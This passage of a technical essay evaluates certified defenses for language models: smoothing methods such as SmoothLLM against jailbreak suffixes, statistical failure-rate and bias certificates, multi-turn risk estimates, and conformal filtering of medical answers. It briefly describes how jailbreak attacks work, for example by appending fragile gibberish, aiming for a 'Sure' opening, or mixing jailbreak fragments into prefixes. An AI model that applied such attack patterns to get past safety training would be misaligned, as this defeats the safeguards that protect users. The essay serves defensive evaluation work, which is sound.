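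If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the software has to try erasing every combination of positions. A 120-token message with up to three inserted tokens requires 288,101 tests. The method also over-blocks by design, because the end of a sentence often changes its meaning. A contract reviewer would often face this problem. For example, suppose a detector looks for clauses that let a tenant sublet freely. Erasing the last few words of "The tenant may sublet the flat with the landlord's written consent" produces exactly such a clause.

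### SmoothLLM and its assumption

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues published in 2023, alters random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the LLM on each copy and checks whether most of the responses comply with a harmful request. It then returns a response that agrees with the majority. Attacks that append near-gibberish to a prompt often stop working when a few characters change, which inspired the method.

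The theorem behind it assumes that an attack is this fragile and fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. It then gives the probability that random alterations will change that many. Suppose the attack has 100 characters, the software alters each with a probability of 10%, and five altered characters are enough to break it. Then 97.6% of the copies are harmless, and the majority vote is almost certain to be right. But if breaking the attack takes 20 altered characters, only about 0.2% of the copies are harmless and the vote fails. A persuasive request in plain English can survive many typing errors because it remains readable.

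Chen and colleagues object that the assumption already implies the robustness that the theorem is meant to prove. That seems right, since no one can verify $k$ for attacks that nobody has invented yet. They therefore compute bounds for SmoothLLM's character changes separately for each request, without the assumption. The last column of the table above shows the results. For GPT-4o the average is 3.84 characters, slightly less than the four changes needed to replace every letter of a four-letter word.

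### Better guesses and training on fragments

Hiding words can make a model less accurate, so CluCERT, the smoothing method by Wang and colleagues, fills the hidden positions with synonyms from a dictionary. It then groups the resulting copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group for the vote. It uses 1,000 altered copies per input and a confidence level of 95%. Because it doesn't call an LLM to fill the gaps, it runs about 6.8 times faster than the method it was compared with.

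With ChatGPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on sentences from film reviews, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. Plain masking gave 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. The mathematics problems are a useful addition because they are not a yes-or-no task, but the final answer is a number, so a majority vote is still possible.

These radii are doubtful because the proof is incomplete. Like the masking bound, it relies on two texts yielding identical copies whenever the software hides all the words in which they differ. But CluCERT replaces each hidden word with a synonym of that word. If an attacker changes "polite" to "rude", one copy gets a synonym of "polite" and the other a synonym of "rude", so the copies differ. Discarding copies outside the largest group causes another problem, because the theorem bounds the vote before this step, and a changed word could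 alter which group is largest. The formula also multiplies the possible shift in the vote by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how stable the replacements are. Any value below 1 enlarges the radius and would need its own proof.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, fine-tune Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests when it can see only some of the tokens. They hide tokens by stopping the network from attending to them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions, and they always leave the operator's instructions visible. The certification used 100,000 samples and about 450 hours on high-end graphics processors. With 70% of the tokens visible, the reported average radius is about 15 tokens.

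The proof in the paper's first version does not support that number. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the software hides every changed token. The printed theorem requires the winning label to lead the other by more than $1 - 2\rho$, but its proof requires a lead of more than $2(1-\rho)$. With 70% of the tokens visible and one changed token, $\rho$ is 0.3. The theorem then requires a lead of more than 0.4, and the proof requires more than 1.4, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1. The proof is right, because if the model switched its label whenever the changed token was visible, it would switch on 70% of the copies and the original label would lose the vote.

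The next table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the proof allows, even for a model that labels every fragment of the original correctly. Accuracy is measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores about 25%.

| Share of tokens visible | Exam accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |
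| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |

The accuracy column doesn't depend on the faulty theorem, so it is still a useful measure of how much smoothing reduces accuracy. Accuracy hardly falls until half the text is gone, which is also when the first certificate becomes possible. A model that can tolerate six changes scores little better than chance. The training may still make the model harder to attack. Cheng and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. But this is a test result, not a guarantee, and several other figures differ between the paper's text and its tables.

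### Why the certificates stop at yes or no

Most of these guarantees cover a detector or a classifier, because they rely on a vote among matching answers, and free-text answers rarely match word for word. An alternative is to certify the share of answers that a checker accepts, but Chen and colleagues find the masking bound too weak for this. The guaranteed share can never exceed $\beta^d$, where $d$ is the number of changed tokens. With $\beta = 0.25$ and two changed tokens, it is at most 6.25%, even if every answer to the original question was acceptable. A detector can work with so small a share, because the operator can set the alarm threshold at a handful of flags in 100,000. But a patient who receives one answer needs it to be acceptable nearly every time, and lowering the threshold doesn't make acceptable answers more likely.

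They also describe certifying that the model will not begin its response with "Sure", because many automated attacks aim for that opening. This turns free text into a yes-or-no property, but the guarantee does not cover attacks that aim for a different opening.

Some professional questions can be reduced to a short answer without losing much. The answer to the limitation question from the legal specification is a yes or no and a date. A system could vote on both, but the accompanying explanation would remain uncertified. The triage system is another candidate, although the limit on over-referral rules out the near-zero threshold that made the published radii possible.

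### Two tokens in a clinical note

Suppose a hospital has a valid certificate with a radius of two tokens for a clinical note of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. The guarantee covers replacing up to two tokens, or 0.1% of the text. Chen and colleagues' certificates do not cover tokens inserted or deleted within the text. That excludes many typing errors, because the software that splits text into tokens often breaks a misspelt word into more pieces than the correct word. Every later token then shifts position, and the measured distance may run into the hundreds. Reordering the sections, repeating a passage or changing the layout also falls outside the radius, though a summary of the record should still be correct after any of these changes.

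The human ceiling can be zero even for a long note, because changing one word can reverse the correct answer. For example, replacing "no" with "a" in "no known penicillin allergy" reverses the answer to whether amoxicillin is safe. A certified radius of two tokens on this note would prove that the system gives the same answer whether or not the patient has the allergy.

The masking bound doesn't depend on the length of the note. A longer note helps only where it repeats itself, because a fact that appears several times is harder to hide. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating each harmful request five times. The human ceiling rose from 2.12 to 14.6 tokens, while the certified radius for masking reached only 3.88 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 6.84 with $\beta = 0.25$. A diagnosis mentioned throughout a note might benefit in the same way, but many of the facts that decide a prescription appear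 only once. If an answer depends on five single tokens, such as a dose and a "not", all five are visible in 59% of the copies at $\beta = 0.1$ and in 1 copy in 100,000 at $\beta = 0.9$. A model that doesn't guess would therefore answer "unknown" to nearly every copy at $\beta = 0.9$, the setting that certifies six changes.

Certification also requires many runs of the model. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies per input, Cheng and colleagues 100,000 and Chen and colleagues a million. For one 2,000-token note, the model would have to read 2 million, 200 million or 2 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, that costs $2, $200 or $2,000. A developer can certify a fixed list of test requests once, but each new patient's note needs its own certificate.

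Smoothing works much better when the harmless changes come from a short list drawn up in advance. Ye, Gong and Liu's *SAFER* (2020) replaces words with randomly chosen synonyms instead of masks. Suppose the list contains a generic drug name and its two brand names, and the software replaces any of the three with a random choice among them. The altered copies then have the same distribution whichever name the patient used, so the vote is equally stable for all three, and the rest of the question stays visible. A clinic could get the same guarantee with one model run instead of thousands by converting every brand name on the list to the generic name before passing the message to the model.

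## Can an error rate be certified over a whole class of questions?

A hospital that can't get a useful proof for each patient's note could instead ask how often its system gets notes wrong. A statistical certificate gives a high-confidence bound on the failure rate over a stated distribution of inputs. It doesn't require access to the model's weights, and it can cover accuracy as well as stability. But it allows some failures and doesn't identify the inputs that cause them.

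The certifier draws $n$ prompts independently from the distribution, and a checker marks each output as acceptable or not. The certifier then uses the number of failures to bound the true failure rate, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method.

### How many samples it takes

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent prompts all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. At a failure rate of 1%, 300 prompts would all succeed only 4.9% of the time. A clean run of 300 therefore rules out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. In general, the bound after a clean run is the rate that solves

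$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The Clopper–Pearson method extends this reasoning to samples with failures. If $k$ of the $n$ outputs fail, the upper bound $p_u$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_u^{\,i}\,(1-p_u)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

One failure among 300 prompts raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, and three failures raise it to 2.6%. The next table shows how many prompts are needed when none fails.

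| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples at 95% confidence | Clean samples at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

(These figures bound the failure rate only from above. Most papers report an interval with two ends and split the 5% between them, which makes the upper end slightly higher. For 300 clean samples it is 1.2%.)

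Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more samples, but making the bound on the failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. A single failure among the samples would raise the number needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000.

The formula doesn't include the number of possible prompts, so a random sample of 300 gives the same bound whether the distribution contains a million prompts or a trillion. This is why the method works for LLMs when listing every input does not. The obstacle is more often the time it takes to judge the answers. If a doctor needs three minutes per answer, 300 answers take 15 hours and 30,000 take 1,500 hours.

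The sample also has to be fresh. If a developer finds a failure, rewrites the system's instructions and tests again on the same 300 prompts, the second result certifies nothing. Fresh samples aren't enough if the developer tries many versions and reports only the best. If 20 versions each fail 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have no failures on its own sample of 300 prompts.

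### Turning a medical knowledge graph into questions

*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) used this method to certify how well models answer questions about a text in the prompt. The work appeared at the AISTATS conference as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026). The figures below come from the April 2025 version of the preprint.

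Their prompts come from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. PrimeKG, a graph for precision medicine, describes about 17,000 diseases with about 4 million links, such as "indication" or "contraindication" between a drug and a disease. The software turns the graph into prompts as follows.

1. It starts from one of nine question patterns. An example is "Which drug treats disease B but is contraindicated for disease A?"
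2. It picks a random set of diseases and drugs whose links in the graph fit the pattern. The graph supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the questions by hand.
3. It words the question with one of at least five templates, for example asking for a drug that "should not be used with" a condition instead of one that is "contraindicated".
4. It writes a short sentence for each relevant link. These sentences form the text that the model has to read.
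5. In the noisy version, it adds distractors and shuffles the sentences. A distractor is a fact about something that is linked in the same way as a step towards the answer but leads elsewhere.
6. It lists several possible answers, only one of them correct, and asks the model to begin with the number of its choice.

Every prompt also contains two worked examples. In one, two drugs treat disease B but only one is contraindicated in disease C, so a model that stops after the first condition could choose the wrong drug.

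A second set of certificates uses Wikidata5m, a graph of about 5 million entries from Wikipedia. The questions follow a chain of links, such as from a television character to the actor and then to the actor's date of birth. Each certificate covers the chains that begin at one entry, and there are 50 starting entries. Wikidata5m lists several names for many entries, so the prompts can vary which name they use. PrimeKG has only one name for each drug or disease, so the medical certificates cover rewording of the question but not a switch from a generic drug name to a brand name, one of the first changes a pharmacist would want covered.

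### What the reading certificates found

For each medical pattern and each Wikidata starting entry, Chaudhary and colleagues drew 250 prompts and computed a 95% interval for the rate of correct answers. The table shows the average lower and upper ends of these intervals for six of the models.

| Model | Medical, no noise | Medical, with noise | General, no noise | General, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
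| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97–100% | 92–98% | 80–89% | 64–75% |
| GPT-4o | 97–100% | 85–95% | 80–89% | 62–74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96–99% | 89–96% | 72–83% | 43–56% |
| Phi-3 14B | 93–98% | 75–85% | 54–66% | 33–45% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 91–97% | 84–92% | 50–63% | 33–45% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43–56% | 39–52% | 30–41% | 22–33% |

Newer models have superseded all six, so these figures are a poor guide to what a hospital would buy today. But they do show the kind of weakness this certificate can detect. Adding noise raised GPT-4o's error rate on the medical questions from almost zero to somewhere between 5% and 15%, even though the prompt contained every fact it needed.

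Part of that drop may have a different cause, because the noisy version also includes the distractors among the possible answers, which makes the wrong options more tempting. The noise-free version also leaves out sentences that could compete with the right ones. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of extra text, a shuffled order and harder options. According to the preprint, the intervals with noise lie consistently below those without it, but its table shows overlaps, for example for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the medical questions.

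Chaudhary and colleagues also compared the certificates with an ordinary test of 50 fixed questions per specification, without noise. On noise-free questions, the test agreed well with the certificates. GPT-4o scored 99% on the medical test, inside its certified range of 97–100%. The researchers conclude that ordinary tests inflate estimates of performance, but the harder distribution lowered the scores, and an ordinary test with the same distractors would probably have shown this too. The statistics add a margin of error and a precise statement of what the result covers. Any test that samples randomly from a stated distribution is already a statistical certificate if its interval is computed correctly.

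The averages also hide differences between the patterns. A model could do very well on eight of them and badly on the ninth, questions about contraindications, so a hospital would need to see the nine certificates separately.

Small changes to the system can require a new certificate. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits. Doing so lowered Llama 3.2 11B's range on noisy medical questions from 84–92% to 79–88%. In a separate experiment on the general questions, asking a small Phi-3 model to reason step by step raised both ends of its range by 11 percentage points.

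### Bias

A failure can also be a difference between two answers. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025), Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues introduced LLMCert-B, which certifies how often a model treats demographic groups alike. Each sample is a set of prompts that are identical except for the group they mention, such as requests to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in the same profession. The software adds the same random prefix to each prompt and runs the model on each one separately, then a bias detector compares the responses.

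Each certificate used 50 samples, at 95% confidence. With so few samples, even a model that fails on none of them gets a lower bound of only 93%. Several models have average intervals of 93–100%, the best result the method could have returned.

On 250 sentences about professions, prefixes of random tokens caused almost no detected bias in any of the nine models. When the prefixes instead mixed pieces of known jailbreaks (texts that get a model to ignore its safety training), the certified rate of unbiased responses was 22–42% for Mistral-7B, 44–67% for GPT-3.5, 80–96% for GPT-4 and 92–100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 gave unbiased responses 99.9% of the time when the researchers used the main jailbreak unchanged, so a test with only that text would have missed its weakness to the mixed prefixes.

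A refusal counts as unbiased, so a model that declines every request would get a perfect certificate. A certificate of equal treatment is therefore useful to a hospital only alongside one for accuracy. The same design would fit the triage specification, where the patient's sex should make no difference to how the model triages a message about fatigue. Each sample would be a pair of messages, and a pair would fail if the model gave them different levels of urgency.

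### Whole conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, certify the risk that a conversation leads to dangerous information. They connect questions with related meanings in a graph and draw random sequences of questions from it. In one version, the next question depends on whether the model refused the last one. Each sample is a whole conversation, so one harmful response anywhere in it counts as a failure. Each certificate uses 50 conversations, checked by GPT-4o.

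DeepSeek-R1 had the worst result. In cybercrime scenarios, the median lower bound on its failure rate was above 70% under one distribution. Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest of the five models, but its median lower bound still reached about 20% for some distributions in the same category. Both models are now out of date.

The certified lower bounds often exceeded the failure rate that Wang and colleagues measured by asking the questions one at a time. A guarantee for single questions therefore may not hold for conversations. The same caution applies to conversations with patients, because Yun and colleagues found that framing mattered more in longer conversations.

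### Programs that describe the distribution

Each of these projects needed its own software for drawing prompts. The specification language Lumos replaces that software with short programs. The programmer describes the possible scenarios as a graph, sets how likely each part is, and writes templates that turn a random piece of the graph into a prompt. Lumos then draws independent samples and passes the results to a statistical method such as Clopper–Pearson.

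A hand-written script can easily produce test prompts that are not independent. Suppose a developer takes 20 patients' messages and tests 50 paraphrases of each. If none of the 1,000 prompts produces a failure, the failure rate would seem to be below 0.3%. But if the paraphrases of a message tend to succeed or fail together, the sample provides little more information than 20 independent messages, for which the bound is about 14%.

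In their Lumos paper, Chaudhary and colleagues encode the earlier certificates and add new ones. They certify that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, gives incorrect and unsafe responses at least 90% of the time in simulated driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. They also combine sampling with BEAVER, a verification method that bounds the probability of a bad response to a single prompt without sampling the responses. With this combination, they report that Qwen-3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

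The Lumos paper also argues that a short program is easier for safety researchers and policymakers to inspect than a long script. That would help a hospital's doctors check whether the distribution resembles their patients. The paper reports that current LLMs can write correct Lumos programs from a description. A clinician would still have to check such a program, because a mistake in the distribution changes what the certificate means without producing an error message.

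### Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

Establishing a failure rate as low as one in a million by sampling alone takes about 3 million runs without a failure. RoMA, a method for measuring robustness, tries to reduce that number by recording how close each run came to failing. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) adapts RoMA from image classifiers to language models that choose between labels. The adapted method estimates the probability that a random change to one particular text alters the label.

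The software makes up to 1,000 versions of the text by replacing words with their neighbours in an embedding. For each version, it records the model's confidence in the runner-up label. It then tests whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, it applies a transformation that may make them fit one. The fitted curve gives the probability of a label change, even if no label changed in the sample.

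Suppose there are two labels, so the label changes when the runner-up's score reaches 0.5. If the runner-up's scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is six standard deviations away, and the bell curve gives a probability of about one in a billion that the label changes. From the same 1,000 clean runs, Clopper–Pearson would only bound that probability at 0.3%.

The much smaller number is valid only if the curve still fits far out in the tail, where there are no data. If one version in 1,000 contains a word that makes the model behave completely differently, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing every such version. The other scores would not reveal the problem, so a goodness-of-fit test on the sample can't rule it out. RoMA's result is therefore better described as an estimate than as a certificate, unless the bell curve is stated as an assumption.

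Levy and colleagues checked RoMA against an exact counting method on networks small enough for both, and the results differed by at most 1%. RoMA took minutes, while exact counting took hours or didn't finish within a day. This is good evidence that RoMA is fast and roughly right on small networks, but an error of 1% is 100 times as large as a target error rate of 1 in 10,000. RoMA's result also depends on which inputs count as neighbours. "Simvastatin" and "rosuvastatin" occur in similar sentences, so an embedding may well place them close together, and RoMA would then count a correct change of answer as a lack of robustness.

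### When the checker is wrong

A certificate bounds the rate at which the checker rejects answers. This equals the failure rate only if the checker makes no mistakes.

Suppose a checker accepts all 30,000 answers in a sample, which certifies a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Doctors then read a random selection of the accepted answers and find that 2% are wrong. That implies about 600 wrong answers in the sample and a true failure rate about 200 times the certified bound. More samples wouldn't help, because the checker would keep accepting the same kinds of wrong answer.

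A checker with a "2% error rate" could also mean something much less serious, namely that it accepts 2% of the wrong answers and catches the rest. Let $q$ be the share of wrong answers that it accepts. It then rejects at least $p(1-q)$ of all answers, so the true failure rate satisfies

$$p \le \frac{p_u}{1-q}$$

With $q = 0.02$, the bound rises only from 0.0100% to 0.0102%. If the checker misses half of the wrong answers ($q = 0.5$), the bound doubles. In the example with 600 wrong answers, the checker missed all of them, so $q = 1$ and there is no bound.

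Measuring $q$ is difficult because it requires many wrong answers, and a good system produces few. Doctors can write wrong answers, but a checker may spot those more easily than a model's own fluent mistakes. Doctors could instead look for errors among the accepted answers, but they would have to read about 30,000 to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are wrong, and the checker would have saved them no work.

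Rejecting correct answers is a safer mistake than accepting wrong ones, but it still raises the bound on the error rate. If a checker rejects 2% of correct answers, even a perfect system has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 300 samples without a rejection, and no number of samples will bring the bound below 2%.

In their study of demographic bias, Chaudhary and colleagues rightly checked the detector against human judgement and reported that the two matched in 76% of cases. A disagreement rate of 24% is far too high for a bound of 93% to describe bias as people see it. Wang and colleagues' figures depend in the same way on GPT-4o's judgement.

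The reading certificates mostly avoid the problem, because their checker only looks for the number of the right option. But in the preprint, one of the worked examples for the medical prompts explains why the fourth option is correct and then gives its number as 2. If the models saw this version, some may have learned to number the options wrongly. The strongest models scored close to 100% without noise, so the error can't have affected them much.

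### Questions that the distribution leaves out

A statistical certificate holds for the distribution that the program samples from, and real questions may follow a different distribution. In the PrimeKG certificates, how often a disease comes up depends on the graph and the sampling program, not on how many patients have it. The questions are also tidy, and the text always contains the answer.

The effect of a mismatch can be bounded if its size is known. If no question is more than $w$ times as common in real use as in the certified distribution, the real failure rate is at most $w$ times the certified bound. Suppose questions about blood thinners make up 1% of the sample but 10% of a cardiology clinic's messages, and the model gets half of them wrong and everything else right. The failure rate is 0.5% in the sample and 5% in the clinic. If the clinic gets a kind of question that the program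 never draws, $w$ is infinite and the certificate does not cover those questions.

A hospital can reduce the mismatch by sampling from its own past messages. A certificate based on those messages applies to future patients only if they ask similar questions. A new drug, an epidemic or a redesigned web form could change the questions. People may also write differently once they know that a machine answers.

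A low average error rate can hide failures on rare, dangerous questions, even when the test questions come from the right distribution. The remedy is to certify those questions separately. A hospital could divide its messages into 20 types, such as questions about children's doses or about drugs in pregnancy, and ask for an error rate of at most 1% on each. To have 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold at once, it would need about 600 samples of each type with no errors, or 12,000 in total. It might not have that many messages of the rare types. It would also have to know in advance which types are dangerous, so it could still miss a failure linked to something nobody thought of, such as a particular brand name.

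### Attackers, and whether a rate is the right thing to certify

A low certified failure rate offers little protection against a determined attacker, who doesn't have to sample prompts at random. If a system fails on 1% of prompts, even somebody who tries 300 random ones has a 95% chance of finding a failure, and can then use it as often as they like. High failure rates are more informative. If the lower bound on the failure rate is 70% for random conversations, an attacker needs hardly any skill, and one who chooses the questions with care could do even better.

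These certificates permit failures, as their developers know. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no certificate for a language model is trivial to refute, because anyone can construct an example on which the model fails. Wang and colleagues add that a yes-or-no verdict can't compare models, since every model would get a "no". These arguments are convincing for broad classes, such as all medical questions or all conversations about a topic. A regulator choosing between two systems learns more from failure rates of 1% and 10% than from the fact that both can fail.

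The reply is less convincing for a narrow class such as the 1,440 triage messages, because a system could plausibly get all of them right. A rate also counts all failures equally, so a system certified at 99% could still give the same fatal advice to every patient who takes a certain pair of drugs. The right requirement for an error like that is that it never happens, even if today's models can't meet it.

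The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. A clinic could draw 300 patients at random and have its doctors prepare a list of harmless rewordings of each patient's message. It would then run the system on every rewording and count a patient as a failure if any answer was unsafe. If there are no failures, the clinic can state with 95% confidence that the system would answer every listed wording safely for at least 99% of such patients. With 720 rewordings per patient, this takes 216,000 runs, which is affordable for short messages. The doctors' time would cost more, because they would have to write or approve the lists and decide what counts as a safe answer for each patient.

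## Can single answers be certified as correct?

A pharmacist who knows that a system fails on at most 1% of questions still doesn't know whether the answer on her screen is one of the failures. Conformal prediction partly addresses this by adjusting each output. Depending on the version, the system returns several candidate answers, deletes part of an answer or declines to answer. The method uses labelled past cases to set how cautious the system must be to keep errors below a chosen rate. That rate is an average over many questions, so the method doesn't certify any single answer.

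### A threshold from past cases

Suppose the triage model gives a probability to each of its three levels, and a clinic's doctors have labelled 100 past messages with the right level. The clinic wants the levels the system returns to include the right one for at least 90% of new messages, so the permitted error rate $\alpha$ is 0.1.

1. For each past message, compute a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the right level. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
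2. Sort the $n$ scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $101 \times 0.9 = 90.9$, so the threshold is the 91st score. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new message, return every level whose score is at most 0.85, which means every level with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives 70% to level 1, 20% to level 2 and 10% to level 0, the system returns levels 1 and 2, and a nurse chooses between them.

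The proof assumes only that the new message and the past ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 101 messages is equally likely. The new message's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 101 (ignoring ties). The returned set contains the right level whenever that rank is 91 or lower, which has a probability of 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th score as the cutoff would have given only 89.1%, which is why the formula uses $n+1$.

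The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the system will then return all three levels for most messages. Stricter targets need more labelled cases, because $\alpha$ can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. A 1% error rate takes at least 99 cases, and a 0.1% rate takes at least 999.

The 90.1% is also an average over all the sets of past messages that the clinic might have collected. The clinic collects only one set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. With 100 cases, about one clinic in 18 would have a true success rate below 85%.

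### What an average permits

Suppose 100 of a specialist clinic's 1,000 patients have the same rare condition. If the system is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else, it meets its 90% target exactly.

The errors can also be concentrated in the cases that nobody reviews. If the system returns a single level for 300 of the 1,000 patients, the clinic may want to act on those without asking a nurse. But all 100 errors could be among them, an error rate of 33%. The guarantee covers the returned sets as a whole, but not the sets with one member on their own.

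### Several candidate answers

With free text, the system can't score every possible answer, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, draw answers from the model one at a time. They drop an answer if it is too similar to an earlier one or if the model gave it a low probability, and stop once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. They set all three cut-offs using labelled cases. This guarantees that, for a chosen share of inputs, at least one answer in the set is acceptable. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence over the choice of labelled cases, which allows for the risk that those cases are unrepresentative.

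In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 attempts per input, the method's average error rates never exceeded the target. But if the model can't produce an acceptable report in 20 attempts for 30% of X-rays, no setting can bring the error rate below 30%, and the method returns nothing when the target is lower than that.

A set of this kind works well for possible diagnoses, which a doctor expects to narrow down. A set of X-ray reports is less useful, because the radiologist knows that one of them is probably acceptable but not which one.

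Quach and colleagues therefore also pick out individual sentences that are likely to be right. Their checker accepts a sentence if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap, is at least 0.4 against some sentence in a radiologist's report. That is far too lenient for clinical use, because contradictory sentences can pass. "There is no pulmonary interstitial edema" scores 0.83 against "There is mild pulmonary interstitial edema". For whole reports they use a stricter checker, which compares 14 findings extracted by a second model.

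### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return one answer and delete its doubtful parts.

1. A language model splits each past answer into separate claims, and people label every claim as true or false.
2. Each claim receives a confidence value. The version that worked best has GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counts how many of them contain the claim.
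3. The score of a past answer is the confidence of its most confident false claim. Deleting every claim up to that value would leave only true ones.
4. The threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score, as before.
5. In a new answer, the system deletes every claim at or below the threshold, and the model joins the rest into a text.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claim. The guarantee doesn't cover what the answers leave out. Suppose the threshold is 0.82 and the answer to the simvastatin question makes three true claims: that simvastatin lowers cholesterol (confidence 0.97), that clarithromycin is an antibiotic (0.95) and that a patient must not take the two drugs together (0.80). The filter keeps the first two and deletes the warning. Under this method, the result counts as correct, as would an empty answer.

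Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They split each dataset in half 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of answers without a false claim was close to the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points, which is unsurprising with only 25 answers to calibrate on.

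Deleting claims one by one can also break an argument. If the filter removes "State A allows six years" but keeps "so the client has until 10 May 2027", the conclusion loses its support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method by using a graph of how claims depend on each other to keep a set that is coherent as well as factual. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies may not be available in practice.

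### What happens to medical answers

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied the filter to GPT-3.5's answers to several thousand medical questions. At a 90% target, the filter kept only 24% of the claims on average. A learned combination of four confidence measures raised that to 39%.

They then let the target vary from question to question, so that the filter could aim to keep at least 70% of each answer. On the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", the filter deleted nearly everything with a 90% target but kept nearly everything with a 63% target. The table compares their results (the last three rows) with those of Mohri and Hashimoto.

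| Questions | Answers with no false claim | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | from about 25% to about 80% | about half |
| Google searches | from about 78% to about 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | from about 75% to about 90% | about 10% |
| Medical, one confidence measure | 90% (target) | 76% |
| Medical, four measures combined | 90% (target) | 61% |
| Medical, variable target | 50–85%, depending on the question | at most 30% in most answers |

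So much text was deleted because some false claims had high confidence, which raises the threshold for every claim. Both models are old, and a newer model that makes fewer high-confidence errors should lose less text.

The labels may have made the loss look worse than it was. GPT-3.5 checked whether a reference answer supported each claim, so a true claim that the reference omitted could count as false. Some references came from physicians and others from language models. A hospital would need its own doctors to label the answers.

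A guarantee could limit the share of claims that are false instead of forbidding false claims altogether. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) considers this kind of guarantee for medical answers. Deleting a claim can increase the share that are false. For example, if one claim in three is false, removing a true one raises the share from a third to a half. The proof by Cherian and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that deletion never increases the loss.

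### Guarantees for subgroups

Cherian and colleagues also showed that the concern about rare conditions is realistic. They filtered biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, this time allowing up to three false claims per biography. With a single threshold, the success rate varied with how often the person's page was viewed, and was substantially lower for people who probably appeared little in the model's training data. When the threshold could depend on page views, the success rate matched the target for every group, but biographies of obscure people lost more of their text.

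The simplest way to get a guarantee for each group is to calibrate each one separately. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this with a different filter in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*. Several LLMs jointly estimate the probability that each claim in an answer is true. The filter then keeps claims, starting with the most probable, as long as the product of their probabilities doesn't fall below a threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps three claims. They report that their filter keeps substantially more text than earlier ones at the same target, but acknowledge that small groups get stricter thresholds and lose more text.

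At a 90% target, a group needs at least nine labelled cases before the filter can safely keep anything, and with exactly nine, the threshold is the most cautious of their scores. A 99% target requires at least 99 cases per group, or 1,980 for a clinic with 20 groups. Groups also overlap, and separate guarantees for women and for patients over 70 do not provide one for women over 70.

No method can give a useful guarantee for every kind of patient, however narrowly defined, without further assumptions about the data. If no past case resembles the new patient, the method has nothing to calibrate on, so only an empty answer is safe. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) compromises by varying the threshold with features of the input, and reports better reliability for subgroups.

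Noh and colleagues consider the variable target of Cherian and colleagues unsuitable for high-stakes work because such work needs a fixed guarantee. Their objection is convincing for answers that go straight to patients, since at 63% more than one answer in three may contain a false claim. A pharmacist who will check the answer anyway may still prefer a nearly complete text marked 63% to two sentences marked 90%.

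### When the mix of cases changes

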